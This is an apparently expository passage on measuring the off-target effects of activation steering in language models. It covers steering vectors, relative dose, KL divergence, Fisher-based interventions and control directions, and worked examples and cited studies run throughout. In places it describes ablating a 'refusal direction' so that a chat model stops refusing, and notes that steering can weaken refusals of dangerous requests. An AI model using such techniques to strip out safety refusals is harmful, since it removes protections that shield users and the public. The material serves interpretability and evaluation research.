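# Measuring the off-target effects of activation steering

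## What activation steering changes and what counts as an off-target effect

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful or less toxic, to raise or lower how often they refuse requests, and to make them agree less readily with a user's opinions. Steering takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

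An off-target effect is any change in the steered model other than the intended one. For example, a model steered for honesty may lose accuracy on science questions, turn curt, or start refusing harmless requests. Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the target behaviour and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. Studying either requires access to a model's internals, which commercial interfaces generally do not provide, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and may not apply to much larger ones.

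### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B Chat and 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, two of the four models that *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compares. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the Llama model and 28 in the Qwen model. At each position, a layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds it to the current vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

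Activations are the numbers at any point in this process, and the residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. An experimenter can also add a vector to the stream, and the later layers will process the sum as they would any other. Some methods intervene slightly earlier. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information between positions. Those outputs flow into the residual stream, so the edit still amounts to adding one constant vector per layer.

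### Building a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in the model's activation space that corresponds, one hopes, to a behaviour. The usual way to find one is difference in means: average the activations on examples that show the behaviour, and subtract the average on examples that do not. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. One of them asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. They ran the question once with the letter for "yes" at the end and once with the letter for "no", recorded the activation at that letter each time, and took the difference. Over N such pairs the vector is

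v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation on the example that shows the behaviour and hᵢ⁻ the activation on its opposite.

Averaging across pairs cancels differences that vary at random and keeps those that are consistent. The target behaviour differs consistently, but other features may too. Panickssery and colleagues observed that activations in their format always separate by answer letter, "A" or "B", regardless of the question. If the honest answer in a dataset were usually "A", the honesty vector would therefore partly represent "answer A". If the honest examples were also longer or more formal than the dishonest ones, the vector would include length and formality. Some off-target effects may therefore be present in the vector before anyone chooses how strongly to apply it.

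There are other ways to compute a steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as "Hate" from "Love". *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) mostly used the main axis of variation among many such differences, but in its comparison of methods for judging how desirable a situation is, the difference between class means did best overall.

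### Adding a direction and removing it

The basic intervention is addition. At a chosen layer the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient, a signed number. A positive coefficient pushes toward the behaviour and a negative one away from it. One fixed choice of vector, layer and coefficient is an operating point, and every measurement of a steered model is a measurement at some operating point.

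The other common operation is ablation, which removes the direction. Zou and colleagues write it as a projection:

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

The fraction measures how far the activation already extends along v, and the formula subtracts that amount. Suppose v is (1, 0) and two inputs have activations (3, 4) and (−1, 4). Adding v with a coefficient of 2 gives (5, 4) and (1, 4), which are still the same distance apart, whereas ablating v gives (0, 4) for both.

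Adding a steering vector shifts the activations by the same amount on every input, even when the model already shows plenty of the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) names this as a major limitation, because the coefficient alone may not determine how the steered model behaves. Ablation avoids that problem, but it has only one setting and cannot push the activations' component along the steering direction past zero.

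### Relative dose

Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, so readers can't use them to tell which paper steered more strongly. Turner and colleagues usually searched between 3 and 20. Panickssery and colleagues reported most results at 1 and −1. Li and colleagues settled on 15 for one model, but their unit is the standard deviation of the activations along the steering direction.

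Even within a single method the same coefficient can mean different strengths, because the added vector lands on activations of very different sizes. Raj therefore divides one length by the other:

relative dose = ‖αv‖ / r

Here r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Suppose, for illustration, that the steering vector has length 10 everywhere.

| Where the vector goes in (invented) | Typical activation length | Relative dose at coefficient 2 | Coefficient for a dose of 0.20 |
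|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, layer 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Model 1, layer 25 | 200 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Model 2, layer 10 | 400 | 0.05 | 8 |

A coefficient of 2 makes a large change in the first row and a small one in the last. Panickssery and colleagues note that in real models the length of residual-stream vectors generally grows exponentially from layer to layer, so the differences can be large. They searched for the best layer using the same multiplier throughout, without rescaling each layer's steering vector, and acknowledged that this could have skewed the result. A layer may seem unresponsive only because the steering vector was small relative to its activations.

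Even at the same relative dose, steering can have different off-target effects at different depths. Raj applied a relative dose of 0.20 at seven depths in four models and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the others. The probability of the measured answer shifted by an average of about 0.036 at 42 percent of the way through the model, and by between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

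### Three ways to miss

Steering can make a model worse at most things, an effect called general degradation. Its text becomes repetitive or irrelevant and its answers less accurate. Large coefficients cause this reliably enough that Panickssery and colleagues capped theirs, after human reading and GPT-4 grading both showed a drop in text quality.

Steering can also cause a behavioural shift, in which another behaviour changes in a definite direction while the text stays competent. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, cite earlier findings that steering a model to be concise can make it seem less expert, and that steering it toward harmless compliance can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. Fluent output is no evidence against such a shift. Ong and colleagues used only coefficients that produced no degenerate text for each vector, and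 still found that many other behaviours changed.

Steering can also fail on some inputs, leaving the target behaviour unchanged or moving it the wrong way. In the Llama 2 experiments, steering for refusal worked on multiple-choice questions, where going from a multiplier of −1 to +1 raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average probability of the refusing answer from 0.56 to 0.86. But in free-form answers from the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4's refusal score on a ten-point scale was almost unchanged, at 4.60 for −1 and 4.62 for +1. For sycophancy, adding the vector for agreeing with the user slightly lowered the larger model's average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Of these two failures, only moving the target the wrong way is strictly an off-target effect. Researchers call inputs where this happens anti-steerable, and an average across inputs can hide them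 completely.

Identifying off-target effects requires a clear statement of the target, which is hard to give for a trait like honesty. Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids asserting false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. The standard test in this area, TruthfulQA, asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and a model can score perfectly on truth by answering "I have no comment" every time. Li and colleagues saw a milder form of this evasiveness in the chat model Vicuna. Their intervention raised its share of truthful answers from 55.6 to 88.6 percent, but the combined score for truth and informativeness rose only from 51.5 to 74.0. Whether the extra evasiveness is an off-target effect depends on whether the experimenter wanted true answers or only wanted to avoid false ones.

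### Three honesty vectors, an invented example

Suppose a team builds three "honesty" vectors for the same model. Each one raises the model's score on a 100-question truthfulness test from 50 to 60. These figures and those below are invented.

| Measurement | Unsteered | Vector A | Vector B | Vector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness test (% true) | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| General-knowledge accuracy (%) | 65 | 65 | 57 | 65 |
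| Fluency (graded 1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Contradicts a user who is right (%) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 22 |
| Refuses a harmless request (%) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

The vectors perform identically on the truthfulness test. The knowledge and fluency scores show that vector B has degraded the model generally, but they show no problem with vector C, because a model can contradict people and decline requests while remaining fluent and knowledgeable. Only the last two rows show vector C's off-target effects. They also suggest an explanation for its ten-point gain in truthfulness. A model that disputes whatever it reads will look more truthful if most test questions contain a popular falsehood, and the test also counts refusals as true answers.

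Based on this table alone, vector A is the specific one. But the table shows only averages, so the net gain of ten true answers could be twelve gained and two lost, or thirty gained and twenty lost. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the vector. The table also doesn't show whether an arbitrary vector of similar strength would have raised the truthfulness score just as much. Researchers use control directions to test this.

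### What the founding papers checked besides the target

Four papers from 2023 established activation steering, and all of them tested for some kind of damage, most often to factual knowledge. Turner and colleagues added a vector for talking about weddings to GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and had it complete 29,774 factual sentences. The vector had a negligible effect on the probability of a correct completion. Li and colleagues found that their truthfulness intervention raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other question sets, including a gain from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They interpreted these gains as the intended effect carrying over to new questions, but improvements outside the target test can also be hard to classify as intended or off-target.

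Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al.) also used MMLU. They drew ten questions from each of its 57 subjects, cut each question to two options, and recorded the average probability of the right answer. Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with each of seven vectors added or subtracted. They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance. That conclusion is generous, because guessing between two options gives 0.50, so a fall to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over chance. The two largest falls came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, which a developer might want to do. Some of these differences could be noise, since the test had only 570 questions.

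Turner and colleagues confirmed that the wedding vector did not worsen GPT-2-XL's predictions of sentences unrelated to weddings. Li and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far steering moved the next-token probabilities on ordinary web text from those of the unsteered model. Steering did make generated text less fluent when Turner and colleagues used it on OPT, a model of 6.7 billion parameters, to turn positive film reviews negative. The disfluency score (lower is better) rose from about 9 to 24.

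Checks on other behaviours were rarer. Li and colleagues counted uninformative answers, and Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting sycophancy slightly improved TruthfulQA scores. Zou and colleagues had models play text-based games that score both success and misconduct. For this test, they trained small add-on weights instead of adding a vector at run time. Pushing a 7-billion-parameter model away from immorality and power-seeking left its average game reward almost unchanged, at 19.4 compared with 19.5 without the push. Pushing it towards them reduced the reward to 16.8.

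Most of these checks would have caught a vector like B. Vector C would have passed nearly all of them, because none of the four papers systematically measured how a vector for one behaviour affected a broad range of others. Another gap was reasoning, which Turner and colleagues acknowledged they had not examined.

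## KL divergence and perplexity on neutral text

A specific intervention should barely change the model's predictions on neutral prompts, which are unrelated to the target behaviour. Checking this requires only the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models on the same text, with no grader or answer key. Researchers usually compare these probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as Li and colleagues did on ordinary web text.

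### Comparing two sets of predictions

At one position in a text, let p be the unsteered model's distribution over the next token and q the steered model's. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Off-target KL is the average of this quantity over neutral prompts.

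Suppose only three tokens are possible. The unsteered model gives them probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the steered model gives (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The divergence is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.1079 − 0.0446 − 0.0405 ≈ 0.023 nats

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Putting the steered one first gives 0.024 here, which is almost the same, but the gap can be large when a rare token becomes common. Suppose steering raises the probability of a refusal's opening word from 0.001 to 0.5, and one other token has the remaining probability. The divergence is 0.69 nats with the unsteered distribution first and 2.76 with the steered one first. If steering instead lowered the word's probability from 0.5 to 0.001, the two figures would swap. The usual order, unsteered first, therefore gives a larger value when steering suppresses something the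 model used to do than when it introduces something new.

### Perplexity

Perplexity depends only on the tokens that actually occur in a text. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln q(yₜ) )

where q(yₜ) is the model's probability for the token at position t, given everything before it. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. To look for off-target effects, an experimenter computes the perplexity of some neutral text with and without steering.

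KL divergence measures how much steering changed the predictions, while perplexity measures whether they got better or worse for that text. In the three-token example, the steered model's loss (the negative log of the probability) is 0.15 higher than before if the text continues with the first token and 0.22 lower if it continues with the second. Over a long text, these increases and decreases can cancel, leaving perplexity flat even though the predictions changed everywhere. The two measures agree on text sampled from the unsteered model, where the expected rise in log perplexity equals the average KL divergence with the unsteered distribution first.

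Some researchers instead use the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered model's answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the logarithm of this perplexity, with a system prompt that asks the unsteered model for aligned behaviour. The score measures how likely the steered text is under the unsteered model, which helps detect garbled output but doesn't measure the effects of steering on neutral prompts. It also doesn't measure answer length, because it is averaged per token. A separate token count showed that one method of steering for compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high coefficients.

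### Why doubling the coefficient quadruples the divergence

For small interventions there is a simple formula for the KL divergence. Let D(α) be the divergence between the unsteered model and the model with αv added to its activations. At α = 0 the two distributions are the same, so D is zero. Since D can never be negative, zero is its minimum, and the slope there is zero too. The first term that survives in a Taylor expansion is therefore the quadratic one:

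D(α) ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output distribution is to small movements of the activation in each direction. To see what vᵀFv contains, differentiate D twice at α = 0. One part of the result is the second derivative of the sum of all probabilities, which vanishes because that sum is always 1. What remains is

vᵀFv = Σ p(y) s(y)²

where s(y) is the rate at which the log probability of token y changes as α increases from zero.

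*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an approximation of the KL divergence for vectors added just before the model computes its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The divergence is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its unsteered probability. In the three-token example, half the variance is 0.021, close to the exact divergence of 0.023. Doubling the logit changes moves the distribution to about (0.49, 0.30, 0.21) and raises the divergence to 0.096, 4.2 times its previous value.

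The variance also explains why two vectors of the same length can change the output by very different amounts. A vector that raises every logit equally has no effect, because only differences between logits matter. Changing only the logits of very unlikely tokens has almost no effect, while raising the logit of one plausible token and lowering that of another has a large effect.

Steering usually happens in earlier layers, where the effect also depends on how the later layers transform the added vector. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) account for this in *FishBack* with the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the final activation responds to changes in the earlier one. They computed the resulting sensitivity matrix exactly for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model with 768-dimensional activations. By their measure of effective rank, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of about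 18 directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. For two 8-billion-parameter models with 4,096-dimensional activations, the figure was between 3 and 6, although the approximation used for them kept only the 50 most sensitive directions. Relative dose depends only on length, so it does not reflect these differences in sensitivity between directions.

The quadratic formula is accurate only for small steps, but useful steering often requires large ones. In a synthetic model, Wang and colleagues took steps that were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius within which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy. The directions it recommended were still nearly optimal, but that doesn't guarantee that its estimate of the divergence was accurate. For steering settings used in practice, it is safer to run the model with and without steering and compute the KL divergence directly.

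### KL as a filter

The simplest use of off-target KL is to reject vectors. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched many candidate directions, taken from different layers and token positions, for one whose removal would stop a chat model from refusing requests. They ran the model on 32 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, with and without each candidate removed, and compared the next-token distributions at the last token of the prompt. They discarded any candidate with an average KL divergence above 0.1, however well it suppressed refusal.

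This filter catches candidates that work by breaking the model, but 0.1 nats is a fairly loose limit. A model choosing between two tokens can go from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.28 and still pass. Because the filter averages over 32 prompts, a model can also pass after a drastic change on one of them. If the model was almost certain of its first token on that prompt and steering cut the token's probability to 5 percent, the divergence there would be 3.0 nats. With no change on the other 31 prompts, the average would be 0.094 nats.

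Researchers can also use a KL score to match control directions to a steering vector, and so compare interventions that disturb the model equally.

### Designing interventions to keep KL low

A filter can only choose among existing vectors, but the quadratic formula can also be used to compute a better one, by fixing how far the target should move and finding the intervention that moves it that far with the least divergence. Suppose two directions move the target equally well, but a step along the first causes 100 times as much divergence as an equal step along the second. Ordinary steering would use both equally. Moving almost entirely along the second produces the same change in the target with about one twenty-fifth of the divergence.

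But the total divergence includes the intended change, so researchers need to separate it out. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, treat each pair of words that differ only in the target concept, such as "run" and "runs", as a single item, and compute the KL divergence over these items and all remaining tokens. Wang and colleagues drop the concept words, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the divergence over those. Both put the unsteered distribution first in the KL divergence. The invented example below shows how the choice of method matters when steering from "run" towards "runs".

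| | run | runs | to | the | KL, all tokens | KL, pairs merged | KL, concept words dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Clean steering | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky steering | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0 |

Both interventions make "runs" three times as likely as "run". The leaky intervention also triples the probability of two unrelated words, "to" and "the". Excluding the concept words "run" and "runs" from the comparison hides this change, because "to" and "the" remain equally likely.

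Park and colleagues saw this kind of leak in Gemma-3-4B when they steered towards third-person verbs in a sentence that ended "to build and", where the model expected words such as "maintain" and "operate". Adding the concept vector directly sent much of the probability to unrelated tokens, including "to", on the way to the target. Their method, which follows the path of least divergence, moved the probability to "maintains" and "operates". Adding the vector directly sometimes did just as well on KL, but it could still change the ranking of the unrelated tokens considerably, so they measured rank changes separately. They steered the final layer in all of these experiments.

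Wang and colleagues extended the approach to earlier layers. They steered three verb forms (third person, progressive and past tense) and compared methods only after each had raised the desired form to the same share of the probability. The table shows each alternative's off-target divergence divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 mean FishBack had the lower divergence. For the two larger models, the table covers early and middle layers.

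| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Turner and colleagues' method | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Best existing method in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack without the sensitivity matrix | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row suggests that the matrix itself accounts for part of the gain. The ratios are medians, and individual cases varied widely. FishBack did worse than difference in means in about three cases out of ten on each model. Its advantage nearly vanished at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, where only 3 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant. The ratios also exclude every case in which either method failed to reach the required level. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, Turner and colleagues' method reached only 13 percent of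 its targets.

Wang and colleagues also selected test sentences in which the three most likely next tokens were all concept words with a combined probability of at least 0.7. This contradicts their statement that concept words had little of the total probability in those sentences, which is the condition under which they argue that the measure can safely leave these words out. Their results therefore show that FishBack better preserves the relative probabilities of the other words, but not how much probability leaked to those words. The results also provide little evidence about neutral prompts, since the target concept was relevant in every sentence.

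Entesari and colleagues use the Fisher matrix as a penalty. They optimise a separate vector for each position in an answer to get a high score from a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) while keeping the estimated divergence low. They put the steered distribution first in the KL divergence, but the order doesn't affect the quadratic formula. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, steering without a penalty reached an average reward of 9.31 and a KL divergence of 162 nats. The Fisher penalty reduced the divergence to 47.5 nats, with a reward of 9.60. Penalising the plain length of the vectors instead reduced it to 0.92 nats, but the reward fell to 8.39, below the 8.89 from sampling 256 unsteered answers and keeping the best one.

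The vectors without a penalty were 1.4 times as long as those with the Fisher penalty. By the quadratic rule, the extra length would roughly double the divergence, but the divergence was 3.4 times as large, so the penalty probably also changed the vectors' directions. The comparison used one setting per penalty, and the length penalty might have done better at a different strength. The same reward model guided the optimisation and scored the results, so the higher reward may not mean better answers.

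### How the measurement affects the number

Entesari and colleagues' figure of 47.5 nats is not directly comparable to Arditi and colleagues' limit of 0.1, because Entesari and colleagues summed the divergence over whole answers, while Arditi and colleagues measured it at one token per prompt. Entesari and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens, so their figure averages at least 0.09 nats per token.

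Averaging over many tokens can make steering look milder than it is. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), the divergence between steered and unsteered chat models was largest in the first few tokens of the answer, especially after harmful prompts, and then quickly levelled off. If the divergence is 2 nats for each of the first three tokens and 0.02 nats for each later token, the average is 2 nats over the first three tokens but only about 0.05 nats over the first 200.

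The measured divergence also depends on which model wrote the text. Entesari and colleagues used answers written by the unsteered model, and point out that this misses changes in what the steered model would go on to write. Suppose steering makes a model open with an apology instead of an answer. If both models read the original answer, the steered model may continue it normally after the first words. If both read the steered model's text, the comparison includes the apology, but the unsteered model may well continue from it in the same way. In both cases most of the divergence falls on the few tokens where the answers first differ, even if the finished answers have nothing in common.

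KL divergence doesn't show which behaviour changed. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes", "Sure" or "No", with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One steering vector changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and another changes them to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.39 nats for both, but the first vector mostly changes the wording, while the second often reverses the answer.

The choice of neutral prompts limits what these averages can detect. Vector C in the earlier example made the model contradict users who were right and refuse harmless requests. A test set of encyclopedia passages might show almost no divergence, because the passages contain no user claims or requests. Even a set of ordinary requests could give a low average if the refusals are concentrated on a few sensitive subjects. If the set includes such cases, reporting the highest values as well as the mean would expose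 them, and reading the steered answers to those prompts would show what had changed.

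## Comparing a steering vector with control directions

A steering vector can raise the score for its target behaviour for reasons unrelated to its intended meaning. For example, a vector meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes could reduce that agreement in at least three ways. It may represent independence from the user's opinion, as intended. It may instead represent the word "No", if most of the non-sycophantic examples used to build it began with that word. Or it may disrupt the model so much that the user's hints no longer affect its answers.

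Researchers try to tell such explanations apart by also applying control directions at a comparable strength. These are vectors that lack the intended meaning or have a different meaning. If the controls move the target score as far as the steering vector does, the change in score is not evidence that the steering vector has its intended meaning.

### Four kinds of control direction

The more similar a control is to the steering vector, the harder it is for the steering vector to outperform it. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a convenient measure of their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

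The weakest control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In a space of d dimensions, its cosine with any fixed vector is typically about 1/√d, or 0.014 when d is 5,000, so it is almost perpendicular to the steering vector and to any other particular direction that affects the model's output. A steering vector that outperforms random vectors does more than an arbitrary change of the same size would, but many vectors that represent the wrong concept would also outperform them.

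A stricter control is a random direction within the part of the space where the activations mostly lie. Activations vary mainly along a limited number of axes, which principal component analysis (PCA) can find. A random mixture of the leading axes is more likely to affect the model than a random direction in the full space.

Stricter still is a vector rebuilt from label-shuffled pairs. The experimenter uses the same pairs and the same averaging, but flips a coin for each pair to decide which member counts as showing the behaviour:

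v_shuffled = (1/N) Σ εᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The topics, wording and format of the examples stay the same. Only the consistent link to the behaviour should disappear, although a good deal of it can survive by chance.

The strictest of the four controls is a vector built in the same way as the steering vector, but from examples of a different behaviour. It is equally coherent but represents another concept. If a vector for formality makes a model as truthful as the honesty vector does, there is little reason to attribute the gain to honesty.

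None of these controls can separate the target from a feature that accompanies it in every pair. If every honest example begins with "No", each coin flip reverses both honesty and "No". Separating the two requires test questions on which honesty and a preference for "No" lead to different answers.

### Matching controls by off-target KL

Giving all the vectors the same length can make for an unfair comparison, because the output may be far more sensitive to one direction than to another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, instead scale every direction until it causes the same off-target KL. The quadratic approximation for small interventions explains what this achieves. Let κ be the chosen divergence. Solving κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv for the coefficient gives

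α ≈ √(2κ) / √(vᵀFv)

Let s be the behaviour score and ∇s its gradient, which contains the rate at which s changes as the activation moves along each coordinate. A small step αv then changes the score by about α(v·∇s), and substituting for α gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

Doubling v doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the length of v cancels. The fraction then measures how far the direction moves the target score for a given amount of disturbance. Two invented directions of equal length show how much this can matter.

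| | v·∇s | vᵀFv | Score change at coefficient 1 | KL at coefficient 1 | Score change at a KL of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction P | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Direction Q | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 2.12 |

P looks more than three times as effective as Q at equal length, but it gets its larger score change by disturbing the model a hundred times as much. At equal KL, Q is therefore three times as effective as P.

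Luo and colleagues adjust each coefficient using only neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour score, until the average divergence over 16 tokens is between 0.09 and 0.11. The match holds only for those prompts and that number of tokens. Measures other than off-target KL can also be used to limit the coefficient. Raj, for example, uses the drop in benchmark accuracy.

### An anti-sycophancy vector and 960 controls

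Luo and colleagues applied this method to a difference-in-means vector for reducing sycophancy, added at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. On 128 forced-choice questions, the vector shifted the gap between the two answers' logits by an average of 4.23 in the intended direction. The researchers then measured the same shift for 960 control directions, 320 of each of three kinds, all matched to the same off-target KL. Their criterion, fixed in advance, was that the steering vector had to beat each kind of control at a significance level of 0.01, after correcting for three comparisons.

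| Control (320 of each) | 95th percentile of the score shift | Controls that beat the steering vector | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 with it | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% | 0.009 |
| Random within the top eight PCA axes | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% | 0.009 |
| Label-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% | 0.016 |

The steering vector beat every random direction and every PCA direction, but four label-shuffled vectors did at least as well. If k of the 320 controls do at least as well as the steering vector, the p-value before correction is (k + 1)/321. Here k is 4, which gives 5/321, or 0.016, so the comparison failed. It would have passed if only two shuffled vectors had done this well.

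On average, the random directions shifted the score by 1.12, or 26.5 percent of the steering vector's effect. The formula for Δs doesn't predict this, because it gives v and −v equal and opposite effects, so random directions should average zero. Disturbing this model seems to have made it less sycophantic on these questions, whatever the direction. The steering vector shifted the score by +4.23 and its reverse by −3.90, so most of the vector's effect depends on its direction, and subtracting 26.5 percent from that effect would be a mistake.

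The second part of the criterion was meant to catch vectors that help on average but harm some questions. It used the seventh-lowest of the 128 individual shifts, roughly the 5th percentile. For the steering vector this value was −1.50, so at least seven questions were anti-steerable, with shifts of −1.50 or lower. The vector failed this part against all three kinds of control. The reported p-values imply that, depending on the kind, between about a quarter and nearly all of the controls did at least as well.

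### Why shuffled controls keep part of the target direction

Flipping a coin for each pair rarely splits the pairs evenly, and any imbalance leaves the control direction with a component along the original vector. In an invented example, each pair's difference has 3 units along a direction common to all pairs and 4 units along its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Averaging the differences of 100 such pairs keeps the 3 common units and shrinks the individual parts to a combined length of 4/√100 = 0.4. The steering vector therefore points almost exactly along the common direction.

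Suppose the coin reverses 45 of the 100 pairs. The ten extra unreversed pairs keep the common parts from cancelling completely, leaving 3 × 10/100 = 0.3 units. The individual parts still come to 0.4, so the shuffled vector has a length of 0.5 and a cosine of about 0.6 with the steering vector. More than a third of all shuffles are at least this uneven, and in half of those most pairs are reversed, so the cosine is negative. The shuffled vector is only about a sixth as long as the steering vector, but matching by KL scales it back up to full strength.

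More data would not help. With 10,000 pairs, a typical surplus of 100 leaves 0.03 common units and the individual parts shrink to 0.04, so the cosine is still 0.6. Luo and colleagues derive the general rule. If dᵢ is the difference within pair i and u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the spread of the cosines is

sd(cos) ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. In the example A is 3/5. For the vector in Qwen3-14B it was 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and example set, all from two related series of Qwen models, the simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

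All four shuffled vectors that beat the steering vector were close copies of it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so their success is little evidence against the steering vector's intended meaning. The p-value remains valid under its own assumption that either orientation of each pair would be equally likely if the labels meant nothing. But the test did not compare the steering vector with vectors that lack the target direction, so anyone who reports a shuffled control should report its cosines too. In the invented example, reversing exactly half the pairs would remove the common part entirely. Luo and colleagues did this in a later experiment by reversing exactly eight pairs in every block of 16.

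Luo and colleagues also used the cosines to see how closely a control must align with the steering vector to shift the score. They grouped all 960 controls by cosine and averaged the score shift in each group.

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Average score shift, as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
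| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 has 9 percent of its squared length along the steering vector, but it produced 73 percent of the effect. Having a larger effect than random directions is therefore weak evidence that this exact vector is the right one, since many rather different vectors would also have had a larger effect. The groups mix three kinds of control that differ in more than their cosines, and the data come from one vector in one layer of one model.

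### A failed test is not evidence of no effect

The preregistered test required the vector to succeed in six comparisons, two against each kind of control: one on the average across questions and one on the worst-affected questions. The vector failed four, so the overall result was negative. This could mean that the vector has no specific effect or that the test is too insensitive to detect one.

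Luo and colleagues tested how sensitive the comparison is for averages by constructing artificial directions with known cosines to the gradient ∇s. The steering vector's cosine was 0.154. An artificial direction with a cosine of 0.15 shifted the score by 3.94, almost as much as the steering vector did, but failed a version of the comparison with 100 controls of each kind. Only directions with a cosine of 0.20 passed. The comparison can therefore miss a direction that works. Luo and colleagues did not run this check for the worst-affected questions, so it is unknown how large an effect must be for that part of the test to detect it.

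The artificial directions also show that the formula for Δs predicts results poorly at this strength. Raising the cosine with the gradient tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, made the effect only 2.5 times as large. The formula still gives a good reason to match by KL.

A negative result would be even less informative if no vector could pass the test. In a separate experiment with 512 questions and 999 controls of each kind, a vector for continuing English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three results remained a pass when the test allowed for a small error in the assumption that the two orientations of a pair are interchangeable.

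### Users who are wrong and users who are right

These controls compare directions on the same questions. If the user is wrong in all of them, the comparison can't show whether an honesty vector makes a model truthful or just makes it disagree with the user, like vector C in the earlier example. In Luo and colleagues' example pairs, the desired answer always began with "No" and the undesired one with "Yes", so there is a real possibility that the vector just makes the model disagree.

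They tested it on 64 science facts from OpenBookQA, a set of school-level questions. For each fact, they wrote a prompt in which the user is wrong and a matching one in which the user is right. They applied steering vectors in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each model, they scored the correct answer in two ways, as a choice between complete responses and as a continuation of the text.

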